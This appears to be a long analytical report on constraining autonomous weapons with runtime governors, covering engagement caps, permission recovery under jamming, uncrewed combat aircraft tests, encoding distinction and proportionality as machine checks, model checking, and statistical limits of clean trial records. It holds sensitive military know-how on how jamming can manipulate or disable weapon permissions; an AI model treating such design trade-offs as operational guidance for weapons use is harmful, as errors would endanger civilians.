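If holding fire would leave the warship exposed to an attack drone and put lives at risk, the governor could hand the decision to an officer, provided enough time remains. Suppose the drone approaches at 50 m/s, the officer needs six seconds to take over, and the gun cannot engage anything closer than 300 metres. The drone covers 300 metres in those six seconds, so the handover has to start before the drone comes within 600 metres. If it starts later, the officer will take over too late to use the gun. The ship could still launch decoys or turn away, and engineers should include such measures among the fallback actions because they may protect the crew without breaking a limit.

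Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which must almost never raise a false alarm, with lift doors, where passengers tolerate false alarms as long as the doors never close on anyone. The gun is a harder case than either because both kinds of mistake can kill. A stricter threshold for identifying drones protects helicopters but puts the crew at greater risk, and a looser one does the reverse. Better sensors can reduce both risks. The captain, who sets the sector limit, can also prepare for a heavy attack by ordering a wider sector in advance.

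**Limits on a whole mission.** To enforce a cap on engagements, the governor needs a counter that goes up when the weapon commits to a strike. If it went up only after a confirmed hit, a controller with a cap of two could launch a third strike while the first two were still in the air. The count also has to survive a restart, or a drone that had used both strikes could restart its computer and receive two more.

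Several weapons may share a cap on strikes. Suppose three drones may make six strikes between them, and their radio links fail after the fifth strike. Each drone might then make the one strike remaining on its own count, for a total of eight. The commander can prevent this by allotting two strikes to each drone before launch, but then one drone may return with both unused while another finds a third lawful target and cannot strike it.

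### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The limits described so far stay fixed during an engagement. But the evidence a weapon needs for a decision can fail and come back within seconds, particularly under electronic attack. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes a rule for this: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

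Oktenli describes a loitering munition inside an area that its commander has approved. Jamming cuts its radio link and disturbs its navigation, and smoke obscures the target. Its software correctly withdraws permission to engage. A moment later, one clean position update arrives. If recovery simply reverses the failure, that single reading restores full permission at once. An enemy who can produce such readings gains some control over when the weapon may fire. Evidence that hovers around a threshold also causes "permission flapping", in which permission repeatedly switches on and off, like the drone's chatter at the edge of its area. Oktenli's proposed remedy resembles a latch that keeps permission withdrawn until the evidence meets the condition for release.

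The process has four parts:

- Before the weapon enters service, its designers state what evidence each kind of action requires. Navigation might need only a working position fix, while an engagement might also need a confirmed target and a current map of protected sites.
- If required evidence fails, the permission ends immediately. It returns only after good evidence has lasted long enough, independent sensors agree, or an operator gives fresh approval.
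- Each permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the munition loses a lorry in smoke and then finds another vehicle, it cannot use its permission for the lorry.
- Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for instance with pulsed jamming, and plot which permissions the weapon holds at each moment.

One objection is that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The essay proposes a minimum set of useful functions that the weapon keeps when its evidence is poor. It might keep navigating, tracking and relaying data, or engage certain classes of target that several onboard sensors can confirm without a radio link.

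Slow recovery works less well against intermittent jamming. Suppose the rule requires 30 seconds of unbroken good evidence, and an enemy jams for one second in every 20. The weapon never gets permission to fire, even though the enemy transmits only 5 per cent of the time. A weapon that recovered at once would lose permission only during that 5 per cent. Slow recovery stops the enemy from choosing when the weapon fires but makes it easier to stop the weapon from firing at all. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can also be harder to locate than continuous jamming.

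The enemy gains less if the munition can recover in another way, such as through agreement between a camera and a radar, neither of which the jammer affects. Engineers could also require 30 good seconds out of the last 40, rather than 30 in a row. The munition would then recover despite this pattern of jamming, but it would also accept evidence from a period that included interference, which the rule is meant to exclude.

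The delay a commander can accept depends on the weapon. A munition circling near a village can usually wait half a minute, and the main risk is that its target may escape. An attack drone at 50 m/s crosses three kilometres in a minute, so the same delay could use up half the time a ship has to defend itself. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs a different recovery rule, but the essay gives no figures for either case and reports no trial or simulation. The case for quick contraction is strong wherever a wrong shot would hit civilians, but only tests against a jammer could show which recovery rule justifies the delay it causes.

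### What collaborative combat aircraft have shown

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force has ordered both into production and plans to buy at least 500 by 2032. Separate companies, including RTX Collins and Shield AI, write the software that flies the missions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the service chose six companies for such software in June 2026.

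Shield AI has published the clearest account of runtime assurance intended for these aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a layer between Hivemind, the company's mission software, and the flight controls. The layer takes over if Hivemind's commands would cause a collision with the ground or another aircraft. Logan, an engineering director at the company, wrote that it would suit aircraft from small drones to collaborative combat aircraft, and that the company intended to offer it to customers by mid-2026.

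The tests Logan reports are more modest. In June 2025 the ground-collision software flew on a Cessna 170, a light aircraft, and issued "Pull Up" alerts at simulated terrain. In August it ran with Hivemind on a remote-control aircraft and intervened when Hivemind planned a route into a simulated hazard. In November a Bearhawk 5, another light aircraft, flew four kinds of encounter with traffic and a test that placed it between traffic and terrain. Logan does not give the number of runs or the rate of failures or false alarms. The tests support the claim that the basic functions work on small aircraft, but none involved a combat jet or a decision to use a weapon.

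The crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off in April 2026 showed how much flight protection depends on correct data about the aircraft. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights. Alexander said that engineers protect the aircraft by putting limits on its commands and scaling them with speed, but those limits did not prevent the crash. Neither account mentions a separate monitor, so the crash did not test runtime assurance, but a monitor that took its weight figure from the same source would have had the same error.

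Both types have since fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. In mid-2026 a YFQ-44A launched one at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril told Breaking Defense (2026) that the flight "demonstrated an end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target". Rogoway reports that the YFQ-42A fired its first in November, after earlier flights had checked that it carried out operators' commands precisely.

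The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will decide on every release. It also quotes a general saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular target and the software handles the launch. If the parameters described only a class of target and an area, the aircraft would be an autonomous weapon. The Air Force has not published the parameters.

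These firings showed that the aircraft can launch a missile on command. A test of a governor would have to include orders to take forbidden shots, such as firing outside the permitted area, and record whether the governor blocked them in time. Neither the Air Force nor the two manufacturers reported such a test in their accounts of the firings.

The Air Force is still looking for ways to check mission decisions. In April 2026 it invited small companies to study the problem, in a call reproduced in HigherGov's *Runtime Assured Autonomy*. According to the call, the advanced autonomy now in development is "difficult, if not impossible, to fully certify" for airworthiness. The Air Force wants monitors that detect both unsafe flight and bad mission plans, and it lists weapon engagement as a possible scenario. The first phase is only a feasibility study.

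The companies may find bad plans much harder to detect than a dive towards the ground. Under the call, monitors should recognise "non-optimal" plans as well as unsafe ones, so they would need to represent the mission's goals and compare alternatives, much as the controller does. The call also warns against false alarms that shut down software responding correctly to an emergency. As a fallback, it suggests sending the aircraft to circle in a safe place, clearing the software's functional states and restarting it, with a return to base or a deliberate ditching as the last resort. On an armed aircraft, engineers would have to ensure that the restart does not erase the count of engagements or the record of withdrawn permissions.

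## Can the laws of war be written as checks a machine can run?

A governor checks each proposed action against its limits. Someone first has to write those limits using only facts the weapon can measure. A boundary or a deadline takes a line or two of code. The legal rules on distinction and proportionality are much harder to write this way, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine's check could ever satisfy them.

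### Places, times and kinds of target

The governor enforces an area limit by testing whether a position lies inside a polygon on the map. It enforces a time window by comparing two clock readings, and a list of approved targets by looking up an entry. Engineers can test these checks thoroughly, but they first have to settle details that the commander's order may leave open. Suppose a vehicle stands 30 metres inside the boundary and the warhead scatters fragments over 50 metres. The governor permits the strike if the rule applies only to the vehicle's position, and blocks it if the rule covers the whole area where fragments may land. Similarly, if a missile launches ten seconds before a deadline and flies for fifteen, the result depends on whether the deadline applies to launch or impact.

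Applying the principle of distinction takes more than a measurement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, quotes the US law of war manual, under which objects are "either military objectives or they are not". A classifier instead returns a label and a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.97". Engineers therefore replace the legal question with a test that permits the shot only if the label is on an approved list and the score is at least 0.95.

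Whoever wrote that test had to judge that objects with this label are military objectives and that 0.95 is certain enough. Even if the scores are accurate, an object that scores exactly 0.95 has a one-in-twenty chance of being something else. The judgement about the label is fairly safe for tanks, but not for lorries, whose legal status can change with their cargo. A better classifier would not help, because the cargo is not visible from outside.

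### Writing one rule

Engineers who work on care robots use a method called SLEEC to turn vague social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into conditions they can test. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five stages. The team first lists what the machine can sense and do, then writes rules with lawyers, ethicists and users. It checks the rules for faults, builds them into the machine, and verifies that the machine obeys them. If the team cannot complete a stage, it cancels the project.

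Each rule has a trigger and a response, and may have exceptions. Under one rule, a home-care robot that finds a person on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the person does not agree, it must not call during those four minutes. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Software that compares the rules finds that the robot cannot obey both if someone falls and refuses help and the alarm sounds a minute later. The team resolves this by shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

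A further check shows that the rule about falls is too strict. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would not call for help. The team limits the exception to responsive people. The robot then needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction.

The same steps can be tried on a weapon. In this invented example, a commander orders a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles in an area, but not while civilians are close by. The munition cannot measure "civilians" or "close by", so the team chooses a proxy, a measurable stand-in: any person in the open within 100 metres of the target. The first draft of the rule is:

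when ShotProposed and insideArea and armouredVehicle then PermitShot

unless personWithin100m then HoldFire

Tank crews often stand beside their vehicles, so this rule would protect many tanks that the commander may lawfully attack. An exception for soldiers would require the munition to distinguish them from civilians, just as the care robot has to detect whether someone is conscious. If no sensor can do that reliably, the team has to keep the strict rule and accept that the munition will pass up some lawful targets.

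The draft has a worse fault. If smoke hides the ground, the camera finds nobody and the governor permits the shot. The team can fix this by making "hold fire" the normal response and permission the exception:

when ShotProposed then HoldFire

unless (insideArea and armouredVehicle and seenClear) then PermitShot

Here seenClear is true only if the camera has viewed the whole 100-metre circle in the last five seconds and found nobody. The governor permits a shot only if A ∧ V ∧ C, where ∧ means "and" and the letters stand for the conditions on the area, the vehicle and the clear surroundings.

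The 100-metre figure is still arbitrary, because a child at 99 metres blocks the strike but one at 101 metres does not. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. "Close by" might be fully true at 50 metres, half true at 100 and false at 150. The weapon could then combine several partial concerns, such as a person at some distance and a building that may be occupied. But it must still either strike or not, so the team would need a cut-off for the combined score, and a commander would find that number harder to picture than 100 metres.

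### Nine rules on a care robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues tested a separate enforcer that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, April 2026). They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they have to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse. Four academic experts reviewed the rules, which led to corrections and an additional rule.

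The team translated each rule into a chain of "if" statements in an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run directly. The enforcer collects the current conditions, runs the model and sends the required action to the robot. The model sometimes has to be more exact than the rule. For example, "the room is too warm" became a temperature of at least 26 degrees Celsius.

For the main test, the team generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct response to each from the rules. The enforcer gave the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which would fit within the 0.4 seconds available to the gun's governor in the earlier example. On average, running the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this. The program that calls the rule model took about 44 milliseconds, more than half of the total, probably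 because it has to update its data and set up each call.

The team ran 5,500 more tests on artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses, and the model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Doubling the length of a rule book would therefore make this step take about four times as long. This would not be a problem for a weapon with a few dozen rules, but a governor containing a whole military manual might produce its result too late.

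The 750 correct answers show that the team translated its rules faithfully. The test did not measure the robot's ability to recognise the conditions, because the test program supplied them. It also could not reveal a mistaken reading of the rules, because the team used the same reading to build the enforcer and to work out the expected answers. A separate demonstration on a humanoid robot used one rule, without its time limits.

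How a rule is read matters when it has several exceptions. In one of the nine rules, when a patient has stopped exercising, the robot shows them the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do, and if they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In the team's encoding, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply, so a patient who finishes every repetition and then feels ill gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds in proportion, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main software.

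In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that applies takes priority, whether or not the earlier ones apply, so the same patient would get a nurse. Suppose a weapon's rule is to permit a shot, unless civilians are near, in which case hold fire, unless the crew is surrendering, in which case hold fire and notify friendly troops. The first encoding would permit a shot at a crew that surrenders with no civilians nearby. An engineer who moved the rule from one tool to the other without rewording it could therefore change whether the weapon may fire on that crew.

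### Dividing harm by advantage

Proportionality is harder to write than distinction because it compares two things that have no common unit.

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, which Kwik, Zurek and van Engers presented at a workshop in 2022, is the most explicit attempt. Its model assigns the legal tests to the steps that commanders already follow when planning an attack. While analysing targets, the system checks that each is a military objective and, among targets that offer a similar advantage, selects the one that endangers civilians least. While choosing a weapon, it tests for proportionality, looks for ways to reduce harm and rejects prohibited weapons. It then repeats the tests for as long as it can still cancel the attack.

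To get numbers, people first score a set of possible outcomes for military advantage, civilian life and other values. A learned model uses these scores to predict the scores of new outcomes, and the system averages them according to how likely each outcome is. If H is the expected harm to civilians and M the expected military advantage, a strike passes the proportionality test if

H / M ≤ p

where p is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

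Suppose the threshold p is 0.5, and the system is considering dropping a small bomb on a supply lorry parked beside a clinic. If training on one panel of officers' scores leads it to rate the harm at 8 and the advantage at 20, the ratio is 0.4 and the strike passes. If training on an equally experienced panel's scores leads it to rate the harm at 12 and the advantage still at 20, the ratio is 0.6 and the strike fails. No experiment could show which panel was right. The threshold also has meaning only relative to the scoring scale, since doubling every harm score would require doubling p to get the same verdicts.

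Averaging also involves a hidden judgement that risks with the same expected deaths are equally bad. A 1 per cent chance of killing 40 people on a school bus and a 40 per cent chance of killing one person each add 0.4 expected deaths, but many commanders would not regard those risks as equal.

Military advantage also changes with the battle. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. The attacker may judge each strike in the context of the whole assault. If the air defences collapse at noon, destroying one more radar at one o'clock may bring almost no advantage. The radar would still look the same to the weapon's sensors, so someone would have to keep updating M.

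Kwik and colleagues keep the legal tests explicit and use learned models only for perception and prediction, so reviewers can see which tests a strike passed and on what numbers. This helps because a commander's private sense of proportion is much harder to inspect. But the ratio still depends on a human judgement, which it only makes visible and consistent. The table of damage levels in Arkin's governor uses no ratio but depends on the same kind of judgement. Kwik and colleagues describe their system as hypothetical, make no claim about whether anyone could build it, and report no trials of it.

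They also point to an easier approach, which is to skip the proportionality test where an attack puts no civilians at risk, since there is no civilian harm to weigh. The munition's rule about a clear 100-metre circle works this way. It replaces a comparison that nobody can calculate with a condition that the system can at least try to check with a camera, but it also rules out many strikes that the law would allow. The circle has to be large enough for the warhead, and the rule does not cover indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on a substation.

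### Must a person make the assessment?

Some lawyers would reject even a check that always gave the right answer, because they read the law as regulating effects and also requiring people to make certain evaluations themselves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrast this reading with one in which the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful.

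In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but argues that people must determine whether each attack is lawful in its particular context. Part of the argument is about whom the law binds. Some of the law's duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Although a governor can enforce a limit, it cannot bear those duties. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who points out that this law is addressed only to human beings.

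The rest of the ICRC's argument is that a formula leaves out context, such as a person's intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to raise it.

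*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders would set out their decisions beforehand for a weapon that acts too fast for them or is out of radio contact. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives that list the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

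The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations that slow down fast engagements and speed up long patrols until a person can follow each decision. The directive would specify the weapon's capabilities, the conditions it may work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and take the action the commander had authorised. Devitt adds that a commander who had only partial information could not be morally responsible for the result.

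Blycha and colleagues recommend a simpler version for weapons that lose communications. The commander fixes the area, the period and the classes of target in advance, and the weapon checks them on board. It has no authority to act outside those limits, whether or not anyone can reach it.

Both Devitt and the ICRC expect the commander to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. Devitt asks for simulations and the ICRC asks for narrow limits because the commander has to be able to foresee what the weapon may do. They disagree mainly about how much a person can foresee, which depends on how fast the situation changes.

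Suppose the facts that make a target lawful change at random, on average once every T minutes. The chance that they change at least once within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). If the legal status of warships in an area changes about once every ten hours, the chance of a change during a half-hour mission is about 5 per cent. If the status of a soldier under fire changes about once every ten minutes, the chance over the same half hour is 95 per cent, and even a one-minute mission has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a time window short enough for ships may be too long for soldiers.

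Devitt's approach assumes either that the relevant facts will stay the same until the strike, or that the planners have imagined each important change and the weapon can recognise it. The ICRC assumes that neither is true around people and ordinary civilian objects, because changes there are too quick and too varied. Its paper says that a person's status can change "within seconds".

Devitt's comparison with advance care directives partly supports the ICRC. Devitt concedes that these directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a small set of functions and will not change its mind. This argument is persuasive for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but much weaker for a drone in a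 city, where other people cause the changes. Devitt argues only that any autonomous weapon its users consider justified should have a directive, not that such uses are justified.

A directive also does not meet the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own, and it does not accept that a self-deactivation device or a special fuse automatically meets the duty. The law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene if that is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. A governor's check just before impact can help the commander take precautions, but it does not excuse a commander who could have kept watch and chose not to.

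Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say states still have to decide how long before the strike a person may make the assessment. Until states do, the safest course for engineers is to design for the stricter reading, which requires narrow limits, a recent human assessment and a working way to call off the attack. A weapon that meets those conditions would also satisfy most people who care only about its effects.

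### When the rule itself is wrong

A governor can enforce its rule correctly and still permit an unlawful strike if the rule misstates the law. Legal texts are easy to misstate. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes the difficulty of formalising the UK's Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words that tell pilots how to fly safely around one another. Some passages can be read in several ways, and formalising the whole text would be impractical. Engineers have to choose which passages to formalise and one meaning for each, and any later proof applies only to the passages and meanings they chose.

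If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The model by Kwik and colleagues turns this rule into a formula that compares two targets. If the advantages are similar and the first target involves less harm, it selects the first; otherwise, it selects the second. Suppose the first target offers an advantage of 20 with no harm, and the second an advantage of 10 with a harm of 2. Because the advantages are not similar, a computer that followed the formula literally would select the second target, which is worse in both respects. A lawyer would understand that the rule does not apply to this pair, but a computer would need that exception written into the formula.

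The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows the harm such a mistake can do on a large scale. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission's report on it as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm without adequate legal control. The scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although the law based their entitlement on what they earned in each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and lawfully claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to owe money, even though the arithmetic was correct.

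Before lawyers see the formula, they should write down concrete cases and the right answer to each, including cases where the rule should not apply. This gives engineers a better chance of finding these errors, because lawyers who see the formula first may simply check that its steps look reasonable. A single case with unequal advantages would have revealed the error in the formula about two targets.

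Cases of this kind do not protect against situations nobody anticipated. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they have no firm way to tell when a rule set is sufficient. Their tools can check whether the rules prevent a list of undesirable outcomes, but someone has to list those outcomes first. De Sanctis and colleagues assume the rules are complete and treat the robot's state as ethically acceptable when no rule is triggered, so their enforcer will not correct a problem that no rule covers.

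Holding fire by default helps when a new situation fails one of the listed conditions. If an unfamiliar vehicle does not look armoured, for example, the munition does not attack it. But the default gives no protection when the situation meets every condition for an unexpected reason. Suppose police officers borrow an armoured carrier to evacuate villagers from shellfire. The governor permits the shot because the vehicle is in the area, it is armoured, and the ground around it is clear, since the villagers are inside.

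A commander who hears about the evacuation can recall the munition if the radio works. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the munition remains a danger to the carrier until its time window closes.

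## What tests and proofs show that the limits hold?

After writing the limits as rules, a team still has to show that the weapon obeys them. It can prove properties of the governor's logic, run simulations, test real hardware, ask people to play the enemy, and study the weapon's record in service. A live trial tests the real weapon but covers only one case, whereas a proof can cover every case of a simplified model. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as nuclear sites, recommends combining proof, simulation and physical tests on the same system.

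### Proving a governor with two rules

Suppose a governor has only two rules: the gun may fire only before 05:00, and only inside its sector. To check the design with a model checker, engineers first reduce it to three yes-or-no facts: whether it is before 05:00, whether the gun points inside its sector, and whether the governor has given permission. That makes 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible states. They then list the steps that can happen:

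- the clock passes 05:00;
- the controller moves the aim into or out of the sector;
- the governor gives permission, if it is before 05:00 and the aim is inside the sector;
- the gun fires, if it has permission.

The engineers want to prove that the gun never fires after 05:00 or outside its sector. The tool starts before 05:00, with the gun aimed inside the sector and not yet permitted to fire, and follows every possible sequence of steps. It soon finds one in which the governor gives permission, the clock passes 05:00 and the gun then fires. In another, the controller moves the aim after the governor has approved the shot. Both rules are correct, but the governor checks them too early.

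The engineers change the design so that permission ends the moment the clock passes 05:00 or the aim leaves the sector. The tool now finds that the gun can reach only five of the eight states. In the three it cannot reach, the gun would have permission after 05:00, while aimed outside the sector, or both, so it can no longer break either rule. A longer run would add nothing, because the tool has already followed every sequence.

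The proof applies to the eight-state model, and applying it to the gun depends on several assumptions. In the model, permission ends instantly, but a real relay might take 20 milliseconds to open. The clock and compass must be right, the program must match the model, there must be no other circuit that can fire the gun, and 05:00 must be the hour the captain meant. Engineers need other evidence for each assumption, such as a timing test for the relay and an inspection of the wiring.

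According to the white paper, a model can also become too large for a computer to check. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so a model with 30 such facts has more than a billion. When a model is too large, engineers simplify it, and each simplification adds an assumption that somebody has to justify.

### A proof inside an assurance case

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A "safety wrapper", which is a governor in the sense used here, sits between the navigation software and the motors. At normal radiation levels the robot patrols at full speed. Above one threshold the wrapper slows the robot down, and above a higher one it stops the robot until someone retrieves it. While the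 robot is slowed or stopped, the wrapper ignores the operator's commands. A weapon's governor that copied this feature would need an exception for orders to stop.

The team used the model checker FDR4 to examine the wrapper's logic. The untimed model had 209 states and 415 transitions, and the timed model had 209 states and 624 transitions. In both, FDR4 proved that the wrapper never gets stuck and is deterministic, meaning that the same events always lead to the same choices.

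Another check compares the wrapper with a specification that pairs each radiation reading with the correct speed. This kind of check can rule out a wrong speed command, but a wrapper that froze after the reading and sent no command would also pass. The proof that the wrapper never gets stuck rules out that failure.

A second tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities. The team assumed a 1 per cent chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone on any move. A robot that makes all four moves therefore has about a 4 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of entering one. If the true chance per move were 5 per cent, the result would be about 19 per cent. PRISM would calculate either result correctly, but only measurements of a real robot could show which chance per move is right.

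The team also wrote software that turns PRISM's results into part of an assurance case. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the software runs PRISM again and redraws the argument. Each property has its own claim, with the formula as context and the result as evidence. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand. The parts of the method that would monitor the robot in use and manage later changes remain future work.

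One of the published formulas shows why a reviewer should read the formula as well as the claim. Its description is that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

which means that every mission is certain, sooner or later, to reach a state with warning-level radiation and the slower mode. But in the team's model, radiation is at a safe level after 90 per cent of successful moves, so about 63 per cent of missions finish without any raised reading. The formula is therefore false in this model even if the wrapper works perfectly. The right formula would state that *whenever* radiation reaches the warning level, the slower mode follows. In an assurance case for a weapon, the same slip could attach a proof to a claim that it does not support.

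### What a clean test record proves

Proof works best on rules with simple inputs. When a rule depends on a learned classifier, the weather or a human crew, engineers have to run trials and count violations.

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of ending in a violation, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

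(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5 per cent of 300-trial test programmes would finish without a violation.

The table applies the bound to the weapon that hunts armoured vehicles on a road used by 1,200 civilian lorries a day. Each trial is one encounter with a civilian lorry, and the testers can run ten a day.

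| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrongful attacks a day at that rate | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 120 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 3,000 |

A month of perfect results could therefore come from a weapon that would attack a dozen civilian lorries a day. The weapon may be far better than that, but the trials cannot show it. The testers would need more than eight years at this pace to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

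One violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 474 trials in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1 per cent. A team may prefer to fix the fault and start counting again, which is reasonable if the fix works. If it does not, each restart gives a bad weapon another chance to pass. A weapon that breaks its limits in 1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a violation, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Assessors should therefore see the abandoned test runs as well as the final one.

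The same arithmetic applies to published results. The care-robot enforcer gave 750 correct responses to random combinations of conditions, which puts an upper bound on its error rate of 1 in 250 such combinations. The new autopilot on the YFQ-42A combat aircraft had made about 43 flights when the aircraft crashed in April 2026. Even if every earlier flight had been perfect, those flights could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 per cent per flight. Outsiders cannot calculate a bound for Shield AI's collision-avoidance tests because they do not have the number of runs.

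Engineers can run some trials without a live weapon by putting the real governor computer and firing circuit on a bench and feeding them simulated proposals. At ten a second, 30,000 proposals take 50 minutes. Such a test can show how often the governor answers late, and whether the circuit stays open if somebody cuts the power halfway through a decision. It doesn't test the radar or the camera, because the engineers simulate the data those sensors would provide. If proofs and bench tests can support the claims about logic and timing, the team can keep its expensive field trials for the sensors, the crew and the weather.

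### Why 300 trials may count as ten

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial gives new information. Field trials seldom do, because testers book a range for a fortnight, borrow a few vehicles and run them past the weapon repeatedly. Suppose they run 30 trials a day for ten days, and whether the weapon makes a mistake depends entirely on the light that day. The 300 trials then contain only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The real bound usually lies between these figures, and testers can estimate where by checking whether mistakes and near misses cluster by day, vehicle or crew.

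The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If only 30 of the 300 took place in fog, the upper bound for fog is about 1 in 10, and a commander operating in fog should use that figure. In the care-robot test, a computer drew the cases at random, which made them independent, but random combinations need not resemble those in a rehabilitation centre.

Scenario coverage is a way to find situations the trials have missed. The team lists the conditions that might matter and checks which combinations it has tried. Five types of target, four kinds of weather, four sensor conditions, three levels of light and three kinds of terrain give 720 combinations, so 300 trials cannot cover them all. But a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover every *pair* of conditions, such as fog with a dirty lens. Those trials would reveal a fault that depends on two conditions but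 could miss one that depends on three.

The list may be incomplete. A witness told a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when many components and people interact, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. Narrower limits leave fewer combinations to test. If the commander rules out fog and night, the same number of trials covers a larger share of those that remain.

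Engineers can also use software to search for failures. For the warship's gun, they might score each simulated engagement by how close the nearest shell lands to the helicopter corridor. Suppose the first engagement gives 400 metres. The software varies the wind, the ship's roll and the drone's path, keeps the changes that reduce the distance, and gets to 250 metres, then 90, and finally finds a shell that lands in the corridor. Because the score is a distance, the software can measure whether each change brings the gun closer to a failure. A pass-or-fail score would have been the same for every engagement before the last.

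A search finds faults more efficiently than random trials, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Ten failures in 1,000 searched cases do not mean that the gun fails 1 per cent of the time, because the software was looking for unusual cases. For the same reason, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate does not apply to a search that finds nothing. It makes sense to search first, fix the faults found, and then estimate the failure rate from a fresh random sample.

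### When a simulation counts as evidence

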